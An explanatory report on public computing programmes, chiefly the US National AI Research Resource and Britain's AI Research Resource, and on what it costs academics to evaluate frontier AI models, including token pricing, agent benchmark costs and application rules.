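# Public computing resources for academic evaluation of frontier AI models

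## What is public AI compute, and what does testing a frontier model require?

Public AI compute is computing power that a government funds and allocates to researchers for AI work, usually free and by application. Most of it is time on supercomputers with many graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. Few universities own enough GPUs to work with the largest models. Some academics want to test the most capable AI models without depending on the companies that build them. This requires access to the models as well as computing power, and a government that provides computing power does not necessarily provide access.

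The US National Science Foundation (NSF) leads the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in 2024 and connects researchers with computers, data and models from federal agencies and private companies. In September 2026, NSF announced a permanent operations center for NAIRR and said the pilot had supported over 800 research projects.

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of government-funded AI supercomputers. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* lists two, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Zenith at the University of Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, takes applications for time on both.

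### Models, tokens and GPU-hours

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how safe it is. A simple evaluation might give a model 300 web tasks, such as finding a product under a certain price, and count how many it completes.

Running a model requires its weights, the numbers it acquires in training that determine its answers. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) uses "open weights" for models whose trained weights anyone may download and run, and "open source" for those that also come with their training data and code. The developer of a closed model does not release the weights, so outsiders can use the model only through the developer or a licensed cloud company.

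The strongest closed model on general sale in December 2026 is Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic. The benchmark table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* puts it ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on most tests. The strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which was 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3 by the reckoning of Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

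Researchers usually reach a closed model through an API (application programming interface), a paid online service. A program sends a request to the company's computers and receives the model's answer. The company bills by the token, a unit of text that is often a short word or a piece of a longer one. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. A test with 1,000 questions of 500 tokens each and answers averaging 200 tokens would cost $12, with $4 for the 500,000 tokens read and $8 for the 200,000 written. It would cost more if the model wrote out long reasoning before each answer.

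Producing those answers is called inference, which means running a trained model to get outputs. The developer or a licensed cloud runs a closed model on computers it controls, and the token price covers the inference. A tester can run an open-weight model on any suitable hardware and measure the computing used in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one GPU used for one hour, so eight GPUs running for ten hours use 80 GPU-hours.

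Public programmes award computing time in this unit, and the award is called an allocation. For example, AIRR's entry-level scheme, the Gateway route, gives successful projects up to 10,000 GPU-hours to use within three months, but no funding, according to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*. The full allocation is enough to keep four or five processors running continuously for that period.

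### Why academics test models, and why it used to be cheap

Most published results on a new model come from its developer. Anthropic ran the robotics test in its Fable 5.2 table internally, and each company's score on one of the cybersecurity benchmarks is based on a different set of tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* includes a score of 61.2% on a coding benchmark that Moonshot built for its own use. There is no particular reason to think these numbers are false, but a developer with a product to sell chooses the tests, the settings and the results to announce.

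Outside testers can ask questions that a developer has no commercial reason to ask. They can also check the tests themselves for flaws that headline scores don't reveal. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a Hugging Face community article, gives two examples from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public project that runs many models through the same nine benchmarks. In one customer-service test about airline bookings, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. HAL also had to drop one of its own test set-ups after finding that benchmark data had leaked into it.

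The US programme has included this kind of work in its purpose from early on. The NAIRR Pilot's *NAIRRPilot Call Instructions* listed testing and evaluating AI systems among the research aims it would support, and *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) gives "benchmarking existing models for capabilities, security, and trust" as an example of a suitable project.

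For years such work fitted a university budget, because most evaluations were lists of questions. Each question took one short exchange with the model, grading often meant comparing the answer with a key, and the test needed no other infrastructure. Large suites could still require a lot of computing. HELM, which Stanford researchers released in 2022, covers 42 kinds of task and took up to 4,200 GPU-hours for a single large open model. But a later analysis found that testers could cut HELM's computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and get nearly the same ranking of models. Another group shrank a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions with an error of about 2%. These reductions work because models tend to differ on a small share of the questions, and the rest add little information.

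It works much less well for agent evaluations, in which a model takes many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Each task is long, and the same model may pass it on one attempt and fail on the next. Hugging Face reports a reduction of at most 2 to 3.5 times for these tests. Agent evaluations also use far more tokens. In one run of MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions, OpenAI's older o1-preview model used 127.5 million input tokens, about 250 times as many as in the question list priced above.

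### The four things an evaluation may need

Evaluating a current model can require access to the model, processors to run it, machines for the test environment, and staff.

Researchers can download an open-weight model, but they have to pay for access to a closed one and accept conditions on its use. Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5.2 through its own API and through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, and by default it keeps users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. The model's safeguards block many requests about cybersecurity and biology or pass them to a less capable model. Testers in either field could therefore measure the safeguards or the less capable model instead, unless Anthropic accepts them into one of its verification programmes.

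The tester then needs hardware to run the downloaded model. According to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, of which about 104 billion are active at any one time. Leaving the rest inactive reduces computation, but they still take up memory. Moonshot made the model by further training Kimi K3, which has the same number of parameters. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3's files as 1.56 terabytes. No single GPU can hold that much, so the tester needs many GPUs linked by fast connections. Models like this are frontier-scale, meaning they resemble frontier models in size and computing needs, though not necessarily in ability.

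The test environment is easier to overlook. An agent needs a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can run commands without harming anything outside, and the tools that the task calls for. Some tasks also need GPUs. MLE-bench gives the agent one GPU for 24 hours in each of its 75 competitions, or 1,800 GPU-hours for one run. The agent uses those hours to train the small models it enters in the competitions, so they don't include inference for the model under test. RE-Bench, from the evaluation group METR, has seven research-engineering tasks of up to eight hours on one to six high-end GPUs, or 56 to 336 GPU-hours for a single pass.

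An evaluation also needs a way to grade the model's work. PaperBench tests whether an agent can reproduce 20 machine-learning papers and scores the attempts against 8,316 criteria, too many for people to check by hand every time. Another model does the grading, and in the standard version it is OpenAI's closed model o3-mini. Testing an open-weight model can therefore still require paying for API calls. A team could use an open-weight grader instead, but would first have to show that its grades agree with o3-mini's.

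Staff design the tests, keep the software running and interpret the failures. In roughly 40% of runs on two of HAL's benchmarks, the environment itself produced errors that a careless tester would have blamed on the model. Comparing models with humans takes even more labour. RE-Bench, for example, used 71 attempts by human experts.

A public supercomputer can meet some of these needs, and which ones depends heavily on the model.

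| Need | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | No; the tester needs an API account and money or credits | Nothing to supply; the weights are free to download |
| Processors to run the model | No; outsiders cannot obtain the weights | Yes, if one project can use enough linked GPUs at once |
| Test environment | Yes, if the machine allows sandboxes and requests to an outside API | Yes, if it allows sandboxes; a closed grader still needs an API |
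| Staff | Some technical support | Some technical support |

Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia superchips but cannot run Claude Fable 5.2. It could host the test environment, and a Gateway allocation of 10,000 GPU-hours would cover that environment for about five runs of MLE-bench. This is a rough comparison, since the benchmark specifies a smaller chip. The researcher would still have to send requests to Claude over the internet and pay for them.

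For Kimi K3.1 Pro, testers could, in principle, use the same allocation to run the weights directly instead of using the API. They can also buy API access from Moonshot at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). But running the weights gives them a copy that stays the same throughout the study and whose internal workings they can inspect, which the API does not offer.

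### Three forms of public help

Governments support this research with time on computers they fund, cloud credits and cash grants. Researchers can use only some of this support to pay API bills.

A project cannot exchange GPU-hours on a public supercomputer for tokens from a model such as Claude. This applies even to the largest AIRR awards, which come to 1.4 million GPU-hours according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

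Cloud credits, which are prepaid use of a commercial cloud, can sometimes pay for access to a frontier model. The cloud company has to sell access to that model, and the terms of the award have to allow credits to be spent on it as well as on rented processors. In July 2026 the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026) offered up to £400,000 of cloud computing to each of about 20 projects. Only small and medium-sized businesses could apply, which ruled out university groups, and applicants would not learn which services the credits covered until after they had won. In the US, NSF lists $20 million in Microsoft Azure credits as a contribution to the NAIRR pilot, along with access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud.

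A cash grant is the most flexible of the three forms. The university can use it to pay an API bill, provided that the funder accepts model access as a research cost. It can also use it to pay salaries, which the other two forms don't cover. Some schemes combine a grant with an allocation. For instance, UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource* states that fellows must also request 10,000 GPU-hours on AIRR before they start. The fellowship money and the computing time are separate awards.

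Developer credits give researchers free or discounted use of a model from the company that built it. They can be hard to distinguish from public support because companies also donate them through public programmes. NSF lists up to $1 million in OpenAI credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and societal impacts, and access to Claude for ten researchers working on climate change. Dahan and colleagues explain that NAIRR applicants can ask for tokens or credits as well as GPU-hours. A professor who wins OpenAI credits this way goes through a government-run review, but OpenAI still supplies the tokens.

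## What does it cost to evaluate a frontier model?

For a test that goes through an API, the bill depends mainly on how many tokens the model uses. A tester can estimate it in advance:

cost = (tasks × attempts per task × tokens per attempt × price per token) + grading + test environment

Lists of questions are cheap to run under this formula. The 1,000-question test in the previous section cost $12 because each question used only 700 tokens. Agents use far more tokens because the model has to reread its whole history at every step. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each step adds 1,000 tokens to the history. The model reads 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second and 100,000 at the last. In total it reads about 5 million tokens, although the history is only 100,000 tokens long.

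AI companies make this rereading cheaper through prompt caching. They store text that the model has already processed and charge much less when the next request repeats it. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest public model, at $8 per million input tokens, $40 per million output tokens, and $0.40 per million cached input tokens. Input that OpenAI stores for reuse costs $10 per million tokens the first time.

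One example is TerminalBench, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands on a computer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) made five attempts at each of 86 TerminalBench tasks, or 430 attempts for one model in one version of the experiment. The example assumes that an attempt uses 2 million tokens on average and takes an hour, and that 90% of the tokens are cached input, 8% new input and 2% output. Grading is free because the benchmark has automatic tests. OpenAI rents out a sandbox with 4 GB of memory for $0.36 an hour.

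| Item | Amount | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 774 million tokens | $0.40 per million | $310 |
| New input | 68.8 million tokens | $10 per million | $688 |
| Output | 17.2 million tokens | $40 per million | $688 |
| Sandboxes | 430 hours | $0.36 per hour | $155 |
| Total | | | About $1,840 |

Without caching, the tokens alone would cost about $7,430. The cost depends just as much on the number of tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 10 million, and if every attempt used them all, the tokens would cost about $8,430 even with caching. Claude Fable 5.2 has the same input and output prices as GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached input tokens.

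Testers who can wait for answers can pay less. OpenAI discounts eligible background requests by 30% if it can take up to two hours to complete them, and by 40% if it can take up to eight. This suits a list of questions, which the tester can send all at once. An agent needs each answer before it can send the next request, so a 100-step task could take over a week with the 30% discount.

### What a large comparison of agents cost

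The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) is one of the few projects to publish detailed accounts of its spending. Using grants and some OpenAI credits, the team ran nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Their software recorded the cost of every model call and spread the work over hundreds of rented virtual machines, which cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. They made 21,730 task attempts for about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt.

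The cost of a run, in which one agent attempts every task in a benchmark, varied widely. Averaged across models, a run cost $13 on ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, and over $450 on Online Mind2Web, which has 300 web tasks. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they estimated it would cost about $20,000. In April 2026, Hugging Face found that runs on the live leaderboard cost from $0.12 on a scientific coding benchmark to $2,829 on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research.

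Model prices explain part of this spread. Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The scaffold (the prompts, tools and control software around a model) also made a large difference.

More expensive runs were often no more accurate. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one scaffold completed 40% of the tasks for $1,577, while GPT-5 with another completed 42% for $171. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper run was at least as accurate as the most expensive one. Kapoor and colleagues also ran four models at a lower and a higher reasoning setting, which controls how much a model reasons before answering. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

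On six of the nine benchmarks, agents that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, so the cheapest set-up may not be good enough. It makes sense for a team with little money to try several scaffolds on a few tasks before paying for a full run.

These are 2025 prices for models that have since been overtaken. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, almost twice the price of Claude Fable 5.2 today. The Online Mind2Web run that Kapoor and colleagues skipped would now cost about $10,700 for the same number of tokens, and caching could reduce that considerably. But evaluations have not necessarily become cheaper, because testers now let agents work for much longer. HAL's agents often used hundreds of thousands of tokens per attempt, whereas McFadyen and colleagues set limits of 5 to 30 million on their main benchmarks.

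### Why repeats matter

HAL's $40,000 paid for a single pass through each combination. Eight passes would have cost about $320,000, by Hugging Face's estimate.

Running a benchmark several times makes the score more precise. If an agent has an even chance of passing each of 50 tasks, the number in one of HAL's coding benchmarks, its score from a single pass has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The tester could not reliably tell it from an agent that was 5 points better. Eight passes would reduce the error to 2.5 points. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so the tester pays eight times as much for a result 2.8 times as precise.

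Repeated runs also measure whether an agent succeeds every time, which a single run can't. Hugging Face cites a customer-service benchmark on which performance fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent had to pass the same task eight times in a row, so more than half of the original score came from tasks the agent sometimes failed. By April 2026, HAL had paused its evaluations of new models to work on reliability.

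Some tasks need fewer repeats than others. For example, an agent that has failed all eight attempts at a task probably doesn't need a ninth. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, has released an open-source tool called optstop, which AISI says continues testing where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

### Benchmarks that need GPUs

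For MLE-bench, RE-Bench and PaperBench, the tester pays for GPUs as well as tokens. Hugging Face estimated the costs using rental prices of $1.50 an hour for an Nvidia A10, a fairly small chip, and $2.50 for the more powerful H100. The table shows the estimated cost of one run of each benchmark and the agent models used in the estimates.

| Benchmark | GPU time | GPU cost | API cost of the agent | Grading |
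|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-bench | 1,800 A10 hours | $2,700 | About $2,800 (o1-preview) | Not included |
| RE-Bench | 56 to 336 H100 hours | $140 to $840 | Not included | Not included |
| PaperBench | 240 A10 hours | $360 | About $8,000 (o1) | $1,320 (o3-mini) |

Free GPU time would have covered about half the cost of the MLE-bench run but less than 4% of the cost of PaperBench. Most of PaperBench's cost comes from the agent reading papers and writing code, and the choice of grader can affect the total more than the hardware does. Grading with o1 instead of o3-mini would have cost about $830 per paper, or $16,600 for all 20, twice the cost of running the agent.

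OpenAI, which created PaperBench, also offers a version called Code-Dev for groups that can't afford the full one. It grades the agent's code without running it. This reduces the total to about $4,200, but the tester no longer learns whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

The API figures are also out of date, because o1-preview and o1 date from 2024. If GPT-6.2 Astra used as many tokens on MLE-bench as o1-preview did, they would cost $1,620 even without caching. The benchmark would still require 1,800 GPU-hours, which would now cost more than the tokens. But a newer model could easily use more tokens in 24 hours than o1-preview did.

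Repeated runs multiply these costs. At the old prices, comparing six models with three runs each would have cost nearly $100,000 on MLE-bench and more than $150,000 on PaperBench.

### Why agent tests are hard to shrink

The 100-fold to 200-fold savings on question lists depend on finding the few questions that best distinguish models. One way to find them is item response theory, a method from exam design that uses past answers to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong candidates from weak ones. A model's answers to a small, well-chosen sample then predict its score on the rest.

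Another way to reduce the cost is to test only the leading models in detail. Flash-HELM, a cheaper procedure for the HELM suite, does this after a rough test of every model.

Agent benchmarks have fewer tasks to remove, since a set of 50 coding tasks can't shrink by a factor of 100. Results also vary between attempts and between scaffolds, so a small sample can easily produce the wrong ranking of two agents. Hugging Face reports a 2- to 3.5-fold saving from keeping only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time. This preserves the ranking reasonably well, even for new scaffolds and later models. It would cut the cost of the $1,577 run on Online Mind2Web to $450 at best, compared with $8 for a 200-fold reduction.

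Another drawback of the filter is that it removes tasks that earlier agents almost always failed, and a jump in a new frontier model's ability would show up first on those tasks. This is less of a problem for ranking ten models than for finding out whether a new model can do something dangerous that earlier models couldn't.

There is no general method for compressing a benchmark that requires the agent to train models. A tester can set a tighter time limit, but this changes what the benchmark measures.

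### How a small budget can hide ability

Most evaluations stop an agent after a fixed number of tokens or steps. This keeps costs predictable, and the limit used to make little difference because older models soon got stuck. AISI and the security company Irregular found that this changed with models released from November 2025 onward. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

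The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. Raising the budget from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore helped about as much as raising it from 1 million to 2 million, but added 25 times as many tokens.

Individual runs at the 50-million limit were still affordable, costing about $10 on average and always less than $60. At that average, five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in AISI's main set of short hacking challenges would cost about $3,550 per model.

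AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures hacking tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Progress over the past year also looked faster with the larger budget, with a trend about 60% steeper.

Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed token limit is more likely to cut them off. AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. Individual tasks vary a lot around this pattern, and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software engineering.

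Extra tokens don't always help. McFadyen and colleagues, most of them at AISI, measured how much frontier models gained from raising the token limit above the highest one in common use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual limit (tokens) | Larger limit (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
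| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are rough estimates. They varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems. The method was also generous, since models could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt and received credit if any was right. In half of the attempts, they were also told whether each answer was correct. Without that feedback, the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 points instead of 15.5. A user with a real problem usually has no one to check the answers, so these figures are a better measure of what a model can reach than of how well it would do in ordinary use.

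This is compatible with HAL's finding that more reasoning often didn't help, because the two teams varied different things. Kapoor and colleagues changed how much a model reasoned, up to 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models. AISI's researchers let the agent continue for much longer, retry after mistakes and summarise its earlier work when the history grew too long. They also tested newer models, which made better use of the longer runs.

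It is hard for a university group to know when to stop paying for more tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, raising the token limit from 16 million to 30 million would improve the score by 0.3 points but could add up to $13,700 to the cost of testing one model, assuming five attempts at each of 100 tasks and the same mix of tokens as in the TerminalBench example. On a hard hacking test, the same money might reveal abilities that nobody had seen.

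Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, the total spending divided by the number of successful attempts. This falls as longer runs start to succeed, then rises when the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already failed. AISI is trying to predict high-budget results from cheaper runs. Until such forecasts are reliable, testers can at least publish the spending limit alongside the score and show whether performance was still rising when they reached it.

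### Cheap runs of an expensive test

A difficult test doesn't have to be expensive to run. Zero Energy is AISI's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network that the model tries to break into. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported in December that both models had succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the model's median cost on the test at $168, for 15.4 hours of work. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. The previous version, GPT-6 Astra, had needed $429 and 42.6 hours. The cost of the test therefore fell by about 60% between the two versions, while OpenAI cut its input and output prices by 20%, so much of the saving came from improvement in the models. Twelve runs at the median cost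 would come to about $2,000, which many research grants could cover.

AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Even one engineer's salary for that time would be many times the cost of the tokens. The formula at the start of this section leaves out this work, which can be the largest expense of a new test.

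AISI also ran the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, which an ordinary API account doesn't allow. OpenAI sells a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, through its Trusted Access programme, but researchers need OpenAI's approval to use it. The model costs $20 per million input tokens and $100 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of GPT-6.2 Astra.

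## What does the US National AI Research Resource give researchers?

NAIRR gives researchers in the US free time on public supercomputers and some donated cloud and AI services. It also provides datasets, software and training. Researchers apply through one website, and NAIRR, which has no supercomputer of its own, matches each successful project with a machine or service that an agency, university or company already runs. Its awards don't include money for research.

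### From a task force to an operations center

The process began with the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in which Congress told NSF and the White House science office to set up a task force to study whether a shared national resource was feasible and draw up a plan for one. According to NSF, the Task Force began work in June 2021 with 12 technical experts, four each from government, universities and private organisations.

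In its final report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the Task Force asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years. The news site MeriTalk reported that the Task Force based the figure on recent costs of computing, data, training and software, and thought NAIRR would need that much to reach initial operating capacity. The budget covered both the organisations that would supply the resources and the one running the programme, according to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President* (2023). The Task Force expected outside providers to own most of the resources, as they do today.

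In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave NSF 90 days to launch a pilot of the resource. NSF launched it in January 2024 with ten other federal agencies and 25 companies and nonprofit organisations, and planned to run it for two years. NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* called the pilot a proof of concept that would encourage investment in the full version.

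President Trump revoked the order, but the pilot continued and his administration later adopted it. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for NSF to work with technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models and data. It also proposed a "lean and sustainable NAIRR operations capability" (text in Emerging Technology Observatory, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025).

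In September 2025, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) invited bids to run an operations center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) announced on September 1, 2026, that the San Diego Supercomputer Center had won the award and would run the new center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC).

NSF describes this as a move from a pilot to a long-term national resource, but the award lasts five years and has conditions. NSF will review the center's performance after 24 months. It may then renew the award for another five years, depending on its priorities, the center's performance and available funding.

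### Where the CREATE AI Act stands

Congress has not yet written NAIRR into law. The CREATE AI Act would do this, and members of both parties have supported it since its first version in July 2023. Committees in both chambers approved that version in 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it did not become law before that Congress ended.

Supporters reintroduced the bill in the House in March 2025. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on June 25, 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB2385* lists no later action. The Senate version, introduced on April 29, 2026, is with the Senate Commerce Committee, according to BillTrack50. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

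For people who test models, the most interesting part of the bill may be its list of resources, which includes "structured access to AI models", according to FedScoop's *Senators take another swing at bill to codify federal AI resource*, as well as AI testbeds and a joint project with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under the pilot, access to closed models depends largely on what companies donate. The Senate version would also let NAIRR charge for access, with a free tier.

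NSF can run NAIRR without the Act, as it has since 2024. But a law would make it harder for a later administration to drop the programme.

### Which machines it offers

NAIRR is a federation of separately owned resources. Most of its supercomputers are at university centers, and NSF supports many of them. The table lists the main GPU machines it offered in January 2026, according to Dahan and colleagues.

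| Machine | Host | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | TACC | 608 Grace Hopper |
| DeltaAI | National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA), Illinois | 456 Grace Hopper |
| Expanse and Expanse AI | San Diego Supercomputer Center | 136 H100, 208 V100 |
| Bridges-2 | Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center | 80 H100, 264 V100 |
| Anvil and Anvil AI | Purdue University | 80 H100, 64 A100 |
| Delta | NCSA | 400 A100, 400 A40 |
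| Jetstream2 | Indiana University | 360 A100 |
| Lonestar6 | TACC | 48 A100 |
| Frontera | TACC | 360 RTX 5000 |

Nvidia makes all of these chips. The H100 is the newest GPU in the table, followed by the A100 and the V100. A Grace Hopper chip combines an H100-generation GPU with a conventional processor. The first five rows list 1,360 H100-generation GPUs, a quarter as many as Isambard-AI has in one machine.

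NAIRR projects also share these machines with other users. A separate NSF programme called ACCESS allocates time on some of them, and researchers can apply to it without having a grant. ACCESS's *Georgia Institute of Technology*, a page of machine descriptions, shows that DeltaAI has 114 nodes, with four chips in each. Nodes are the linked computers that make up a supercomputer. A model too large for four chips has to run across several of them.

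Some of the other resources are less conventional. Jetstream2 is a cloud, and Chameleon gives users direct control of the hardware, so either could be more convenient than a standard supercomputer for building sandboxes for agents. San Diego's Voyager has 42 nodes, each with eight of Intel's Gaudi AI chips, and Pittsburgh's Neocortex has two very large processors from Cerebras. Software written for Nvidia chips may need changes to run on Voyager or Neocortex.

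The Energy Department offers a testbed at Argonne National Laboratory with four kinds of specialised AI hardware. At the launch, it also promised time on Summit, then one of the world's fastest supercomputers. NSF's page of partner contributions still lists that promise, but Summit was not among the machines available in January 2026.

Other agencies mostly contribute data, such as NASA's datasets for building AI models and the Agriculture Department's farm census. The National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department lead NAIRR Secure, the part of the programme that handles research with sensitive data. Little of this matters for testing general-purpose models, unless the test involves medical records or other restricted material.

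### How to apply

There are four kinds of project:

- **Research Resources** is the standard route for most research.
- **Start-Up Projects** give up to three months on one resource, so that a team can set up its software and measure how much time it needs.
- **Educational Resources** are for courses and training.
- **Deep Partnerships** involve working closely with a company, and each has its own deadlines and conditions.

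The applicant and everyone else on the project must work through an eligible organisation in the US. Most resources don't require US citizenship, but a few do. The project must involve AI, and the team must make its results openly available.

An application for the standard route is at most three pages. About one page covers the scientific goal, the methods and the timetable, and another covers the resources needed. The rest describes the team and the technical support it wants. Reviewers consider how well the project fits NAIRR's focus areas, whether the method is feasible, and whether the team is ready to start and has justified the amount requested.

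Applicants have to show how they calculated their resource estimate. For example, a team that wanted to test four agents on MLE-bench, with three runs each, would need 12 runs at 1,800 GPU-hours each, so it would ask for 21,600 GPU-hours. It would also have to say which machine it wanted and how it knew that the test would run there. If the agents used a closed model, the team could ask for tokens or credits in the same application.

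A start-up project is a good way to get evidence for these numbers. The applicant fills in an online form, with an optional one-page document, and NAIRR reviews it within two weeks. A small team might not need anything larger. Cornell researchers used a start-up allocation for KnotGym, a simulated environment that tests whether AI systems can tie and untie ropes, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*.

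The program reviews standard applications about once a month, with a soft deadline on the 15th. At least two reviewers read each proposal. A committee then matches successful projects with resources, and may assign a different amount or machine than the applicant requested. Applicants hear the result within three months, and successful applicants wait another one to three weeks for access, so a team that applied on January 15 might not start until early May.

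The matching committee includes a representative of every organisation that provides resources, so a company might learn in advance that a team plans to test its model. Applicants who ask only for government-funded resources can have NAIRR hide their proposal from private partners, but a team that needs donated tokens from the company can't use this option.

### What has changed since 2024

The pilot's older guidance is still online and differs from the current rules. The table compares the older guidance, from the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* and the 2024 call in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, with the 2026 guidance. The 2026 guidance comes from Dahan and colleagues and from Atkins, Miller and Cuma (2026), in *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot*.

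| Rule | 2024 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Decision on applications sent by the 15th | By the end of the same month (Argonne) or the next (FAQ) | Within three months |
| Time to use an award | 12 months | Up to 12 months; up to three for start-up projects |
| Upper limit on requests | None | None given, but the matching committee may change the amount |
| Companies | Start-ups and small businesses with federal grants | Commercial organisations may be eligible |
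| Money for research | None; applicants should already have funding | None; applicants describe any funding they have |

The longer wait is the biggest change for evaluators, though actual waits may be shorter than the times NAIRR gives applicants. There is no upper limit, but a team can't count on getting thousands of GPUs. If a good proposal asks for more than a machine has available, NAIRR will move it to other resources and meet as much of the request as it can.

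NAIRR can provide the computing for an evaluation, but researchers need outside funding to pay the people who design it and check the results, which is a serious obstacle for some groups. NSF grants are a common source of this money. Starting in April 2025, NSF terminated many of them, including some on deepfake detection. The Department of Government Efficiency had judged the terminated grants too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*.

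### What companies donated and what remains

Companies promised a lot of computing for the pilot. Nvidia's contribution was worth $30 million, including $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud service. By January 2026, several of the cloud donations were paused.

| Company | Promised contribution | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $24 million of DGX Cloud time, plus software and training | DGX Cloud on pause |
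| Microsoft | $20 million in Azure credits | Available |
| Amazon Web Services | Cloud credits for at least 20 projects | On pause |
| Google | Notebook licences, datasets, and help with competitions and red teaming | Google Cloud on pause |
| Voltage Park | One million H100 hours | Available |
| Cerebras | Up to four exaflops of AI computing | Cerebras CS-2 available |
| Groq | Its inference service for up to 10 research teams | Available |

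"Available" here means only that researchers could apply for the resource. NSF's page lists what was originally promised but not how much is left, so Microsoft's $20 million doesn't show what an applicant can get now.

Voltage Park, a cloud company, joined after the launch and donated a million GPU-hours. At the rental price of $2.50 an hour used in the previous section, they would be worth about $2.5 million, or a tenth of Nvidia's DGX Cloud donation. The 1,360 newest GPUs in NAIRR's public machines could supply the same number of hours in a month if they ran constantly. Donated hardware has been a useful supplement, but public supercomputers are a much steadier source of computing because a company can stop donating at any time, while a university center usually runs a machine for several years.

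Some donors provide models instead of hardware, and these offers have their own limits. In January 2026, NAIRR still listed Anthropic and OpenAI among its model providers.

### How many projects it has supported

NSF and San Diego both published totals in September 2026. NSF says the pilot has supported over 800 research projects. Bruch says it supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. These numbers probably don't conflict, since the second also includes people who used NAIRR for teaching.

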